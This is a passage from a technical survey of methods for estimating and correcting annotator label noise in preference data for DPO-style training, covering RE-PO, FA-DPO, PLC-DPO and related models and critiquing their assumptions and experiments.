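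Each round of EM improves the fit, but the procedure may stop at a local optimum, so the starting guess matters. The model also doesn't use the text of the answers, so it can't account for one of them being garbled. If every pair has only one label, the model can't estimate label noise.

Crowd-BT, a 2013 model by Xi Chen and colleagues for ranking items from crowdsourced comparisons, fills part of this gap. It gives each item a score, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and each annotator a reliability. The probability that annotator k chooses y_a is

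q_k(z) = ρ_k σ(r_a − r_b) + (1 − ρ_k) σ(r_b − r_a).

Crowd-BT uses the mixing equation with a flip rate of 1 − ρ_k for annotator k. Unlike Dawid-Skene, it allows η(z) to lie between 0 and 1, and it can use pairs with a single label because other comparisons of the same items also inform the scores. In most preference datasets, however, a response appears in only one pair, so the scores have to come from a model that takes the text as input.

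### RE-PO step by step

RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses the language model in training for this purpose. Let v be the DPO margin in favour of the recorded winner, so v = u(z) if the recorded label is 0 and v = −u(z) if it is 1. RE-PO first computes the probability that the recorded label is correct:

w = ρ_k σ(v) / [ρ_k σ(v) + (1 − ρ_k) σ(−v)].

On the log-odds scale, this becomes logit w = v + logit ρ_k. For an annotator with ρ_k = 0.9, the second term is 2.2. If the model scores both responses equally (v = 0), w is 0.9. If it scores the recorded loser slightly higher (v = −1), w falls to 0.77, and if it scores the loser much higher (v = −4), w is 0.14.

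RE-PO then trains the model on a weighted loss,

−w log σ(v) − (1 − w) log σ(−v),

whose minimum is at σ(v) = w. At v = −4, σ(v) is only 0.02, so a label with w = 0.14 still pulls the model towards the recorded winner, but with about an eighth of the force it has in ordinary DPO. The pull is towards the recorded loser only if ρ_k is below ½. Finally, the method sets ρ_k to the average w over annotator k's labels. In practice it does this gradually, moving ρ_k a tenth of the way towards the average of the current batch. Every ρ_k starts at 0.9 in the main experiments.

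In one pair that Cao and colleagues inspected, the prompt asked for a document's topic as a single number. The response labeled as preferred gave the right number, then invented and answered a long series of further questions. The rejected response gave the same number with a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 0.037 probability that this label was correct, which seems reasonable, though the paper shows only two such cases.

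### What the recovery theorem assumes

Cao and colleagues prove that repeated updates of ρ_k converge to the annotator's true reliability if the data are unlimited, ρ_k starts strictly between 0 and 1, and the model's predictions σ(u(z)) already equal η(z) and are not all ½. Their proof shows that the log-likelihood is strictly concave in ρ_k, so it has only one peak.

The theorem's result depends mainly on its condition on the model. Under symmetric noise, the mixing equation has two unknowns, η(z) and the flip rate, and this condition supplies η(z). A developer who already knew η(z) could calculate the flip rate directly from q(z) and would have little need to clean the labels.

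If the model is wrong, the noise estimate will be wrong too. Suppose η is 0.74 for a set of pairs and no annotator makes errors, but the model predicts 0.9. The update then converges to ρ_k = 0.8, so RE-PO estimates 20% noise in labels that have none. Suppose instead that the labels are noisy and the model has learned q(z), as it would from ordinary training on them. Its predictions then match the labels without a noise term, so ρ_k converges to 1 and RE-PO estimates zero noise.

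A reliability of 1 is also a fixed point of the update, whatever the model predicts, because every w is then 1 and so is their average. Starting at 1 therefore gives plain DPO. The theorem excludes this starting value, but the range Cao and colleagues give for their algorithm, 0.5 to 1, includes it.

With a flexible model, RE-PO's noise estimate can drift to zero from any starting ρ above ½. Suppose each pair has one label and the model can fit each pair separately. All margins begin at 0, so with ρ = 0.9 every w is 0.9, and training moves every v to 2.2. In the next round, logit w is 2.2 + 2.2, so w rises to 0.988. After one more round, it exceeds 0.999. Real training stops earlier and shares parameters between pairs, which slows or prevents the drift but makes the estimate depend on those choices as well as on the labels.

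Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration condition is idealised, but argue that they start from strong models with good preference behaviour. This may not help much with DPO, because the margins are all 0 when training begins, however good the model is. Every prediction is then ½, which the theorem rules out. Any calibration the margins acquire has to come from training on the noisy labels.

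Knowing who labelled each pair helps to estimate the annotators' relative reliability. Suppose that on similar pairs annotator 1 chooses y_a 74% of the time and annotator 2 does so 62% of the time. Since 2q_k − 1 = (2ρ_k − 1)(2η − 1), the value of 2ρ_k − 1 is twice as large for annotator 1. These rates fit reliabilities of 1 and 0.75 with η = 0.74, but they also fit reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.65 with η = 0.9. The labels therefore identify the more reliable annotator but not the noise level. The three-label theorem doesn't make the noise level identifiable for RE-PO either, because RE-PO's likelihood treats the votes on a pair as if each had its own clean label.

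### RE-PO's experiments

To test the theorem, Cao and colleagues took preference pairs derived from UltraFeedback, treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth, and trained a half-billion-parameter model on copies of the data with some labels flipped. With one simulated annotator, the estimated reliability closely followed the true value as they added noise. With two, RE-PO's estimate stayed stable for the annotator whose labels they left unchanged and fell as the other's reliability declined.

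This is better than expected from the theory alone, and it shows that the method can work when the model is only roughly calibrated. But the test was favourable because the added flips were independent of the text, as the method assumes, whereas human errors may follow patterns that a model can learn.

The MultiPref results are closer to real use, since each of the 227 annotators gets their own ρ_k. Cao and colleagues trained two models and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares their answers with reference answers. These are the win rates in per cent, adjusted for answer length:

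| Base model | Judge | DPO | RE-PO with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Main judge | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 30.2 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Main judge | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 36.3 | 40.4 |

The gains are consistent across both judges. But the comparison doesn't include a version where all annotators share one ρ, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from knowing who gave each label.

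Much of RE-PO's gain may not depend on knowing who gave each label. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues used datasets without annotator names and treated all the labels as coming from one person. RE-PO still raised the length-adjusted win rate for all eight combinations of two models and four losses, by up to 7 points. The largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5% for DPO on Mistral-7B, depended on starting ρ at 0.9. Starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave between 30.9% and 31.4%. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount and estimates nothing, reached 29.7%. It beat RE-PO in two of the eight combinations.

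The starting value also affects the reliability estimates. On MultiPref, most annotators' estimates end up near 1, and a higher starting value moves them closer to 1. A group of annotators keeps clearly lower estimates at every starting value tested. This roughly matches what the two-annotator example above predicts, that relative reliabilities are stable but the overall level is uncertain.

### Judging users by which model they prefer

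Ordinary users rarely label the same pair as anyone else, because they write their own prompts. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to judge their reliability anyway. Chatbots that ask users to pick the better of two responses usually generate both with the same model. Cai and Li would use two different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often than users who click at random, who should choose it half the time.

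Let μ be the rate at which careful people prefer the stronger model. User j then chooses it at the rate

½ + a_j (μ − ½),

where a_j is the user's attentiveness, between 0 for random clicking and 1 for full attention. In the notation used here, a_j is 2ρ_j − 1. If μ is 0.7 and a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, a_j is 0.5 and the user's reliability is 0.75. The calculation doesn't look at the prompts or the responses. EM estimates how attentiveness varies across users, and the developer trains only on labels from users above some threshold.

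Cai and Li point out that this model isn't identifiable on its own, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 behaves exactly like a user with a_j = 0.2 and μ = 1. They therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and prove that EM then recovers the true distribution as the numbers of users and labels grow. They suggest estimating μ from a few tens of comparisons by engineers or language experts, so the method still needs a small amount of trusted data.

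With only 50 expert labels, the standard error of μ is about 0.065. If the estimate were one standard error lower, at 0.635 instead of 0.7, the user above would appear to have an attentiveness of 0.74 instead of 0.5. Even if μ is exact, the standard error of a_j is still about 0.25 after 100 labels.

Cai and Li report that filtering by attentiveness improved the trained models, but the filter could also remove careful users with unusual needs. Someone who wants short answers may have good reasons to prefer the weaker model, and someone who asks easy questions may find the two models equally good, so both would look inattentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account when users differ in this way.

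### Confusion matrices for inconsistent feedback

Huang and colleagues make fuller use of annotator names with a version of Dawid-Skene that gives each annotator a three-by-three matrix. The rows are for the clean label (y_a, tie or y_b) and the columns for the recorded one. The matrix can represent habits such as calling a tie to avoid a decision. After fitting the matrices, they pick the most probable clean label for each comparison, discard the ties and train on the rest. The training loss gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree.

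With Llama-3-8B and DPO on MultiPref, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most other combinations of model, loss and dataset also improved, although Qwen2.5-7B with DPO fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard. When Huang and colleagues kept the weights but removed the reliability estimates, the Llama scores fell to 35.8% and 42.5%, so most of the gain came from inferring the labels.

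The fitted model also labels 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when the votes are averaged. Part of the improvement may therefore come from dropping close comparisons. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler filter, which removed comparisons where annotators had reported low confidence. Without estimating reliability, this filter achieved about half of the Arena-Hard gain, scoring 45.2% on Arena-Hard and 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2.

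Huang and colleagues' other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so they used the position of each vote in the record as a stand-in. "Annotator 3" is whoever gave the third vote. Training still improved on most measures, which is useful for developers with similar data but weakens the case that the gains come from estimating each annotator's reliability.

Huang and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.646 for the 227 annotators in MultiPref, while RE-PO put most of them near 1. The two estimates measure different things. Huang and colleagues average over three possible labels, so random clicking would score only a third, and they count every departure from the single inferred answer as an error. RE-PO can instead attribute some of that disagreement to a preference probability near ½. Some of the lowest scores in Huang and colleagues' study belonged to people who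 had labelled only a few comparisons.

### When disagreement is not error

Counting disagreement as error makes sense only if each pair has one right answer. Suppose η = 0.84 for every pair and nobody makes errors. Two raters then agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, the same agreement rate that gave ε = 0.16 at the start of this section. More generally, when each rater has their own clean label, the two-rater formula returns the smaller of q and 1 − q, which is the earlier upper bound on symmetric noise. For η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the formula gives 0.26.

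Some disagreement comes from vague criteria, as in the early *BeaverTails* labels. Fitting Dawid-Skene to those labels would have given low reliability scores to annotators who had only interpreted the criteria differently.

Asking the same rater twice can help separate errors from differences between people. Suppose each rater has a stable view of a pair and makes fresh, independent errors each time they see it. Let B be the rate at which raters repeat their own choice, and A the rate at which two different raters agree. Then

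2B − 1 = (1 − 2ε)² and 2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε)² (2η − 1)².

If B = 0.68 and A = 0.615, the first equation gives ε = 0.2 and the second gives η = 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which response the majority prefers. This recovers both numbers in the running example, which would be impossible with single labels, however many there were. When η varies between pairs, the second equation gives an average of (2η − 1)².

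The method fails if raters remember their first answer or misread the pair in the same way twice. It also assumes that they have a stable view, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives reasons to doubt. The gaps described earlier, of 15 points or more between one annotator's scores, occurred in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. The paper also examines 44 of the PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. One annotator rated the reply to a simple "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

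The paper attributes 25 of these 44 cases to people having no real preference, and 14 to preferences that people form on the spot. In one of those 14, the same person rated a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model at 87 and 54. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. Only four cases looked like task errors, such as careless reading. These shares depend on the paper's own classification and describe only the inconsistent ratings. People also scored responses one at a time, and a shift of 15 points may not change which of two responses scores higher.

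The paper argues that adding parameters to a noise model doesn't solve this problem, because the cases call for different treatment. Training on a preference of 0.75 is defensible if someone chooses y_a in 75% of contexts, but there is nothing to learn from the label of someone who has no view. The distinction makes little difference for a pair on which nobody has a view, since q is about 0.5 and both readings lead to a margin near zero. It matters when only some raters have a view, because the labels of the others dilute their preferences.

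Repeated questions can't detect differences in how raters interpret a criterion. One rater may take "helpful" to mean "informative" and another may take it to mean "emotionally supportive", so they may disagree even if each is perfectly consistent. The paper recommends finding such cases with interviews or statistical tests for differences between groups.

Knowing who gave each label can also reveal a minority view. People whose preferences depart from the majority's on half of the pairs have a reliability near ½, just like people who click at random. But two people who share such a view almost always agree with each other, while two random clickers agree half the time. Dawid-Skene and RE-PO don't make this comparison, so both would largely ignore the minority. If an annotator disagrees with the majority on most pairs, ρ_k can fall well below ½, and RE-PO then trains the model towards the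 opposite of what that person chose.

### When raters make the same mistakes

The agreement-based estimate is too high when annotators genuinely prefer different responses and too low when they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes can be harder to notice because they look like consensus.

In the test with padded lists described earlier, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases, so they agreed in at least 19 (83%). An analyst who had only their labels would estimate an error rate below 10%, but the actual rate was 91%.

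A shared bias can also distort the estimate when it affects only part of a dataset. Suppose raters are wrong 10% of the time on 80% of pairs. On the other 20%, the worse answer is longer, and they choose it 90% of the time. Their agreement rate is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 on both kinds of pair, so the formula gives ε = 0.10, but the true error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Collecting more votes from the same kind of rater only makes the majority more likely to choose the longer, worse answer on those pairs.

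Human errors can also be biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, annotators with less consistent ratings tended to rate prompts as less harmful (correlation −0.65). The paper found no demographic or psychological traits that would let a developer screen out these annotators in advance, and reports that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

Adding one careful rater to a biased pool can make the biased raters look more accurate than the careful one. Suppose two raters have the length bias above and a true error rate of 0.26 each, and a third has no length bias and an error rate of 0.10 on every pair. The two biased raters agree with each other 82% of the time, and each agrees with the careful rater 69% of the time. The three-rater formula then assigns an error rate of 0.10 to each biased rater and 0.26 to the careful one. A training method that weighted labels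 by these estimates would give the biased raters' labels more weight than the careful rater's.

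## Can a flip probability be estimated for each pair?

Repeated labels and annotator names can show which raters make more mistakes, but usually not which pairs cause them. A rater with a reliability of 0.9 might be right about every short answer and guess on the long ones. Most datasets have one label per pair, so an estimate of a single pair's flip probability, ε(z), has to draw on other pairs. FA-DPO assumes that pairs with similar features, such as length, have similar flip probabilities. PLC-DPO checks each label against the preferences the model has learned so far.

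### FA-DPO's flip model

FA-DPO, short for Flipping-Aware DPO, is the method Xu and colleagues developed from the idea that tiring or confusing pairs lead to more mistakes. It uses a logistic regression for the flip probability:

ε(z) = σ(ω · h(z) + ω0).

Here h(z) is a list of six numbers that describe the pair, ω contains a weight for each, and ω0 is a constant. The six numbers are the average over the two responses, and the absolute difference between them, for each of these quantities:

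- length
- log-probability under the language model in training, which reflects how hard the text is to predict
- implicit reward, which is the response's own term in the margin u(z)

Swapping the two responses leaves all six numbers unchanged, so the flip probability is the same whichever response the dataset names as the winner.

Suppose that only average length matters and that ε(z) = σ(−3 + 0.5ℓ), where ℓ is that average in hundreds of words. The flip probability is then 0.12 at 200 words, 0.50 at 600 and 0.73 at 800. Unlike most of the methods described so far, FA-DPO allows flip probabilities above ½, which mean that a recorded label is more likely to be wrong than right.

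Training alternates between the flip model and the language model:

1. In a warm-up phase, train the language model on the noisy labels with ordinary DPO.
2. Hold the language model fixed and update the flip model, so that the mixed prediction ε(z) + (1 − 2ε(z))σ(u(z)) fits the recorded labels better.
3. Hold the flip model fixed and update the language model to improve the same fit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on new batches.

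The warm-up relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual labels. If the language model does the same, its early preferences will be a reasonable guide to which labels are wrong.

### What the two theorems require

Xu and colleagues prove two theorems about FA-DPO. One of them, the consistency theorem, states that FA-DPO's loss on noisy labels is minimized at the same point as the DPO loss on clean ones. For the pair with η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the mixed prediction equals q = 0.74 when σ(u) = 0.9, and DPO would also learn σ(u) = 0.9 from clean labels.

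This result requires the correct ε(z) for every pair. If the flip model gave 0.1 instead of 0.2, training would lead to σ(u) = 0.8. The proof also excludes ε(z) = ½, where the labels contain no information about the preference. Finally, the proof minimises over all possible margins, so the language model has to be flexible enough to reach the right ones.

The convergence theorem is about the flip model's weights. If gradient descent uses a small enough step size α, then

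‖ω_(t+1) − ω\*‖² ≤ (1 − αμ) ‖ω_t − ω\*‖²,

where ω\* contains the true weights and μ is a positive constant. The squared error therefore shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. The theorem applies to the average loss over unlimited data and needs these conditions:

- The language model's predictions σ(u(z)) already equal the clean preferences η(z).
- The features and weights are bounded, and no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.
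- The clean preferences stay at least some fixed distance away from ½. The proof adds this condition because a pair with η = ½ has q = ½ at every flip probability.
- The starting weights are close enough to the true ones.

The loss for fitting the flip model is guaranteed to be convex only if every clean preference is 0 or 1, in which case the last condition is unnecessary. With intermediate preferences, the loss can curve downward far from the solution, so Xu and colleagues' description of the fit as a convex logistic regression does not always hold.

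The consistency theorem for recovering clean preferences assumes that the flip probabilities are known, and the convergence theorem for estimating flip probabilities assumes that the clean preferences are known. Xu and colleagues say that the convergence theorem justifies the alternating updates, but these updates start with neither quantity known. When DPO training begins, every margin is 0, so every predicted preference is ½ and the two reward features are the same for all pairs. The conditions of the convergence theorem therefore fail at the start, and the warm-up has to make them hold using noisy labels.

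### Why the likelihood does not settle the estimate

FA-DPO's loss depends only on the mixed prediction q(z), so every combination of preferences and flip probabilities that gives the same q(z) fits the labels equally well. Restricting the flip model to a few features rules out some of these combinations but leaves many others.

Suppose that in a dataset, q is 0.90 for short pairs and 0.74 for long ones. FA-DPO could fit this with equally strong preferences in both groups, η = 0.9, and a 20% flip rate for the long pairs. Or there may be no labeling errors, and people may disagree more about long answers because the questions are more open-ended. Any flip rate from 0 to 0.26 for the long pairs gives the same likelihood, provided the language model can learn weaker preferences between long answers. A logistic function of length can produce all of these rates.

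To narrow the range, we also need to assume something about the preferences. If we knew that preference strength didn't depend on length, we could conclude that 1 − 2ε is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6 times as large for long pairs as for short ones. As with annotators of differing reliability, we would then know which group is noisier but not how noisy either one is, because flip rates of 0 for short pairs and 0.20 for long ones fit this ratio, and so do 0.10 and 0.26.

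FA-DPO also has an exact mirror solution, at least when its flip model uses only length. Reversing the signs of ω, ω0 and every margin changes each ε(z) to 1 − ε(z) and each predicted preference to its opposite, which leaves the mixed prediction unchanged. Other methods exclude this solution by assuming that flip probabilities are below ½, but FA-DPO doesn't. Which solution it finds depends on the warm-up with ordinary DPO, which starts by learning the preferences that most recorded labels support.

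The warm-up also affects the estimated noise level. Consider a group of pairs with identical features, for which the language model predicts the same preference p throughout. With the language model fixed, the best-fitting flip probability is

ε = (p − q) / (2p − 1).

For the same labels, with q = 0.74, this is 0.20 if the warm-up ends at p = 0.9, 0.10 if it ends at p = 0.8, and zero if it ends at p = 0.74. If the warm-up ends early, at p = 0.55, the formula gives a negative number and the flip model can only move towards zero. If p is still 0.55 but the recorded majority in the group goes the other way, so that q = 0.26, the formula gives 2.9 and the flip model moves towards 1. A short warm-up therefore tends to push the estimates to the extremes.

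### The reward margin as evidence of difficulty and error

FA-DPO uses the margin u(z) in two ways. The flip model uses its absolute value as a measure of difficulty, since a small margin suggests that the responses are close in quality and mistakes are more likely. In the mixed prediction, the margin's sign and size help decide whether a particular label is an error, since a label that contradicts a large margin is suspicious. Both uses are reasonable, but both give wrong evidence if the margins are wrong.

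For example, suppose that a dataset has no errors but the language model is overconfident, with margins twice as large as they should be. The true preference is then σ(u/2), while the model predicts σ(u). The mixed prediction can still match the labels exactly if the flip probability depends on the margin as follows:

| Margin u | Model's prediction σ(u) | True preference σ(u/2) | Flip probability that fits |
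|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

A logistic function of |u| can approximate the last column. The fit would only reflect the model's overconfidence, though it would look like a plausible finding that raters make more mistakes on close calls. Margins also change during training, so the estimated flip probabilities can change even though the labels stay the same.

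### FA-DPO's experiments

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO by flipping labels in two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-Golden. They first removed UltraFeedback pairs whose quality scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. HH-Golden is a version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF that replaces the original winning answers with better, generated ones.

The tests of FA-DPO used a logistic noise model, with the same kinds of features as FA-DPO, to choose which labels to flip. The noise model gave each pair a score between 0 and 1, and only pairs that scored above 0.8 were flipped. The model was adjusted until the desired share of pairs passed that threshold. FA-DPO's own flip model could use only the two length features in these tests, to imitate the mismatch between a fitted model and real noise.

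The following table gives the accuracy of Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, on unflipped UltraFeedback test pairs. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs for which the model's implicit reward is higher for the preferred response.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
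| 30% | 55.4 | 56.9 | 71.0 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |

At 40% flips, DPO is close to chance, while FA-DPO is almost as accurate as it was without added noise. The gap is even larger on HH-Golden, where FA-DPO reaches 98.8% and DPO 58.6%. FA-DPO also beats DPO when larger models are trained on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, by 78.9% to 65.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 78.5% to 62.1% for Mistral-7B. These figures are averages over five random samples of test pairs, so they give little indication of how much the results would vary between training runs.

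Surprisingly, FA-DPO does better with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, probably because of how Xu and colleagues simulated the noise. A pair's features completely determine whether its label is flipped, so a method that learns which pairs have scores above 0.8 can reverse their labels and recover the clean dataset. If raters instead made random errors on 40% of pairs, no method could fully recover the lost information.

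The simulation also suits FA-DPO in other ways. If length largely determines the flips, nearly all labels are right in one range of lengths and nearly all are wrong in another. A language model that learns general preferences from the correct labels will disagree with most labels in the second range, and the flip model can link these disagreements to length. Removing close pairs from UltraFeedback makes those general preferences easier to learn. The noise also violates robust DPO's assumption of one shared flip rate, so the comparison shows how much that assumption hurts robust DPO more than how well FA-DPO would handle human errors.

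In the published version of the paper, Xu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.935 between the predicted flip probabilities and what they call the actual ones, with the predictions accounting for 87% of the variation. The predictions also have a correlation of 0.951 with the average length of the two responses. But the "actual" probabilities appear to be the noise model's scores, and with a threshold of 0.8, the noise model flips every pair that scores above the threshold and no others. The correlation therefore shows that FA-DPO recovered the pattern behind the flips, but not that a prediction of 0.3 means a 30% chance of error. It also suggests that the mismatch was mild, since length alone could predict most of the variation in the scores.

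The warm-up was essential. On HH-Golden with 20% flips, Xu and colleagues tried three schedules for the alternating updates, with and without a warm-up. Accuracy was between 96.8% and 98.6% with the warm-up and between 77.0% and 85.0% without it. Plain DPO reached 83.5% at the same noise level, so the flip model helped little or not at all without a warm-up. This fits the analysis above, because the warm-up changes where training starts but not which solutions fit the labels.

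Higher accuracy didn't always lead to much better responses. Xu and colleagues also had a language model compare each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, FA-DPO won 69.8% of these comparisons and DPO won 64.4%, even though DPO's accuracy was near chance. The difference was much larger on HH-Golden, where FA-DPO won 78.6% and DPO won 26.9%.

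Xu and colleagues used all six features in FA-DPO only when they added no flips. In that setting, its accuracy on UltraFeedback was about five points higher than DPO's, but its win rate was essentially the same (66.9% against 67.0%). The accuracy gain is encouraging because any noise in those labels was already in the dataset. However, nobody knows which of those labels are wrong, so the flip probabilities that depend on the reward margin have never been compared with known errors.

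### How PLC-DPO sorts pairs

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the margin more directly, without a separate noise model. Its method, posterior label correction, gives each pair three weights, one for each possibility: that its label is clean, flipped, or close to a tie.

Let v again be the margin in favour of the recorded winner. PLC-DPO keeps a running average m and standard deviation d of the margins during training, and computes the standardised margin s = (v − m)/d. It then gives each possibility a score:

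- clean: log a_clean + s/τ_dir
- flipped: log a_flip − s/τ_dir
- tie: log a_tie − |s|/τ_tie

The constants a are starting weights, and τ_dir and τ_tie (0.55 and 1.15 by default) control how quickly the scores change with s. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving weights that add up to 1.

The clean weight multiplies the plain DPO loss, the flip weight multiplies the loss for the opposite label, and the tie weight multiplies a penalty on large margins. PLC-DPO mixes this combined loss with the plain DPO loss, relying more on the combined loss when one weight is clearly larger than the others. By default, the first 7% of training uses only the plain DPO loss. The method treats the weights as constants in each update, so the language model can't lower its loss by changing how it classifies a pair.

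Cho and colleagues state that the weights are not calibrated probabilities. The reason is that they depend on the standardised margin, which can be negative even when the language model agrees with the recorded label. Suppose that the average margin is 1, the standard deviation is 1, and a pair has a margin of v = 0.5. The language model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.62. But the margin is below average, so the standardised margin is s = −0.5. With equal starting weights, the flip weight is then 0.70, the tie weight is 0.18 and the clean weight is only 0.11.

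Unless all margins are equal, some pairs will have below-average margins, so PLC-DPO can assign high flip weights even in a dataset without label errors. The weights are therefore better suited to ranking suspicious labels than to estimating ε(z).

### Can a model find errors in its own training labels?

A method that judges labels by the model's margin can reinforce the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly prefers one response, a correct label for the other looks like an error. Training on the reversed label strengthens the wrong preference, which makes similar correct labels look even more like errors.

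Cho and colleagues ran several tests for this kind of self-confirmation. In one, they flipped a random 20% of UltraFeedback labels. The average flip weight was 0.473 for the flipped pairs and 0.197 for the others. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one with probability 0.731 (the AUROC), compared with 0.5 for chance. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training gave almost the same AUROC, 0.734. The first 20% of training contributed only 1.9% of the total correction, so early mistakes had little direct influence.

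Flip weights also predicted which labels a separate reward model would disagree with, with an AUROC of 0.779 on 8,000 held-out pairs without added noise. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of these labels. This shows that the flip weights don't depend only on the quirks of one language model. But the two models may have learned the same biases, and a label can be correct even when both models disagree with it.

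These results are reassuring about random errors, which have no connection to what the model gets wrong. Cho and colleagues also flipped pairs they describe as hard, and the results were much worse:

| Pairs flipped | Average flip weight, flipped pairs | Average flip weight, other pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | 0.275 | 0.293 |
| 10% | 0.179 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
| 20% | 0.401 | 0.421 | 0.493 |
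| 30% | 0.554 | 0.434 | 0.592 |

With 5 or 10% of pairs flipped, the method scored the flipped labels as less suspicious than the unflipped ones, and at 20% it did no better than chance. One possible reason is that the model already ranked the wrong response higher in many of these pairs, so flipping the label made it match the model's ranking. Cho and colleagues emphasise that the AUROC and the average flip weight both rise with noise. They also caution that the unflipped pairs may contain natural errors. Such errors could lower the AUROC, but they don't easily explain why the flipped pairs had an average weight of only 0.074.

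Many human errors may be of the kind that the margin misses. The length bias that Verhoeven and colleagues found in reward models could also make correct labels look wrong. Suppose a user chose a very short answer but the model gives the long one a probability of 0.9, so the user's label has v = −2.2. With the same average and standard deviation as before, s is −3.2 and the flip weight is above 0.99. PLC-DPO would then reverse a label that may be correct, which would increase the length bias.

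Using predictions from a model that hasn't seen the pair's label doesn't solve this problem. PLC-DPO already comes close to using such predictions, because it trains for one epoch and computes each pair's weight before updating on that pair. This keeps the weight from reflecting a memorised label, but the weight can still reflect a bias the model learned from other pairs. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be misleading when the trained model and the reference model share systematic errors.

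### Ties and human disagreement

Cho and colleagues separately tested the tie weight against human votes. They applied a model trained on UltraFeedback to the comparisons in MultiPref, without training it further. The average tie weight was 0.081 for comparisons with unanimous votes, 0.090 for those with split votes, and 0.100 for those where a tie was the most common vote.

The order is right, and with thousands of comparisons the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But they are too small to be much use for judging a single pair, since the average weight was only 0.1 even when annotators mostly called a tie. In another test, Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal quality scores. The flip weight detected these artificial ties slightly better than the tie weight (AUROC 0.66 vs. 0.62), so the method may treat some ties as errors.

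### Older approaches from image classification

FA-DPO and PLC-DPO both try to recover a pair's preference as well as its noise. Yang and colleagues call estimating each example's noise from noisy labels alone an ill-posed problem. They make the task easier by redefining the correct label as the Bayes-optimal label, which is the most probable clean label for an example. For a preference pair, this is the response that most people would choose.

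Their method first selects examples whose Bayes-optimal label is certain, using the threshold given earlier, (1 + c)/2 for an assumed noise limit of c. It then trains a neural network on these examples to predict how often the recorded label differs from the Bayes-optimal one, and applies the network to every example. Finally, it uses the predicted rates to correct a classifier's training loss.

On CIFAR-10, with 40% of labels flipped in a way that depended on the image, the classifier reached 72.0% accuracy, versus 58.6% with ordinary training. Yang and colleagues set the limit to 0.3 in all their experiments but generated the artificial noise with a limit of 0.6. The guarantee therefore didn't strictly apply, but the method still worked well.

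For preference pairs, switching to the Bayes-optimal label removes the part of the problem that matters most. If η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the Bayes-optimal label is y_a, and the recorded label differs from it 26% of the time, which is 1 − q. This rate counts every minority preference as noise. A loss corrected with it would treat y_a as the only right answer and push the margin towards infinity, when the correct target is 2.2. The method could still help a developer who only wants to know which response most people prefer.

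Another approach is to assume that similar examples have similar flip probabilities, as Cheng and colleagues do. FA-DPO assumes more strictly that two pairs with the same six features have exactly the same flip probability. But someone has to decide which pairs count as similar. Two pairs can match in length and predictability even if one is about a calendar date and the other is about relationship advice, and raters probably make mistakes on them at different rates.

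The causal approach of Yao and colleagues uses information about how the examples were generated. If an image's true class helps determine what it looks like, images form clusters that can be used to infer something about their classes, even without labels. In most preference datasets, the responses exist before anyone judges them, so the text alone is weak evidence of how strongly people prefer one response. HH-Golden is an exception, because the intended winner is always the newly generated answer. A model can learn to recognise those answers by their style, which may be why plain DPO reached 98.9% accuracy there before Xu and colleagues flipped any labels.

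## How do the estimates enter the preference loss, and what does an error in them cost?

A developer with an estimate of the flip rate can use it to correct for label noise during training. In the running example, η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, so plain DPO learns the noisy label probability of 0.74. The goal is to learn 0.9 from the same labels. The four methods below are all meant to correct for the noise, but one moves the prediction further from 0.9.

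As before, v is the margin in favour of the recorded winner. The DPO loss on a record is ℓ(v) = −log σ(v), and the loss for the opposite label is ℓ(−v).

### Four ways to correct the loss

Label smoothing treats every recorded label as partly wrong. Eric Mitchell proposed it for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues write its loss as

(1 − ε) ℓ(v) + ε ℓ(−v).

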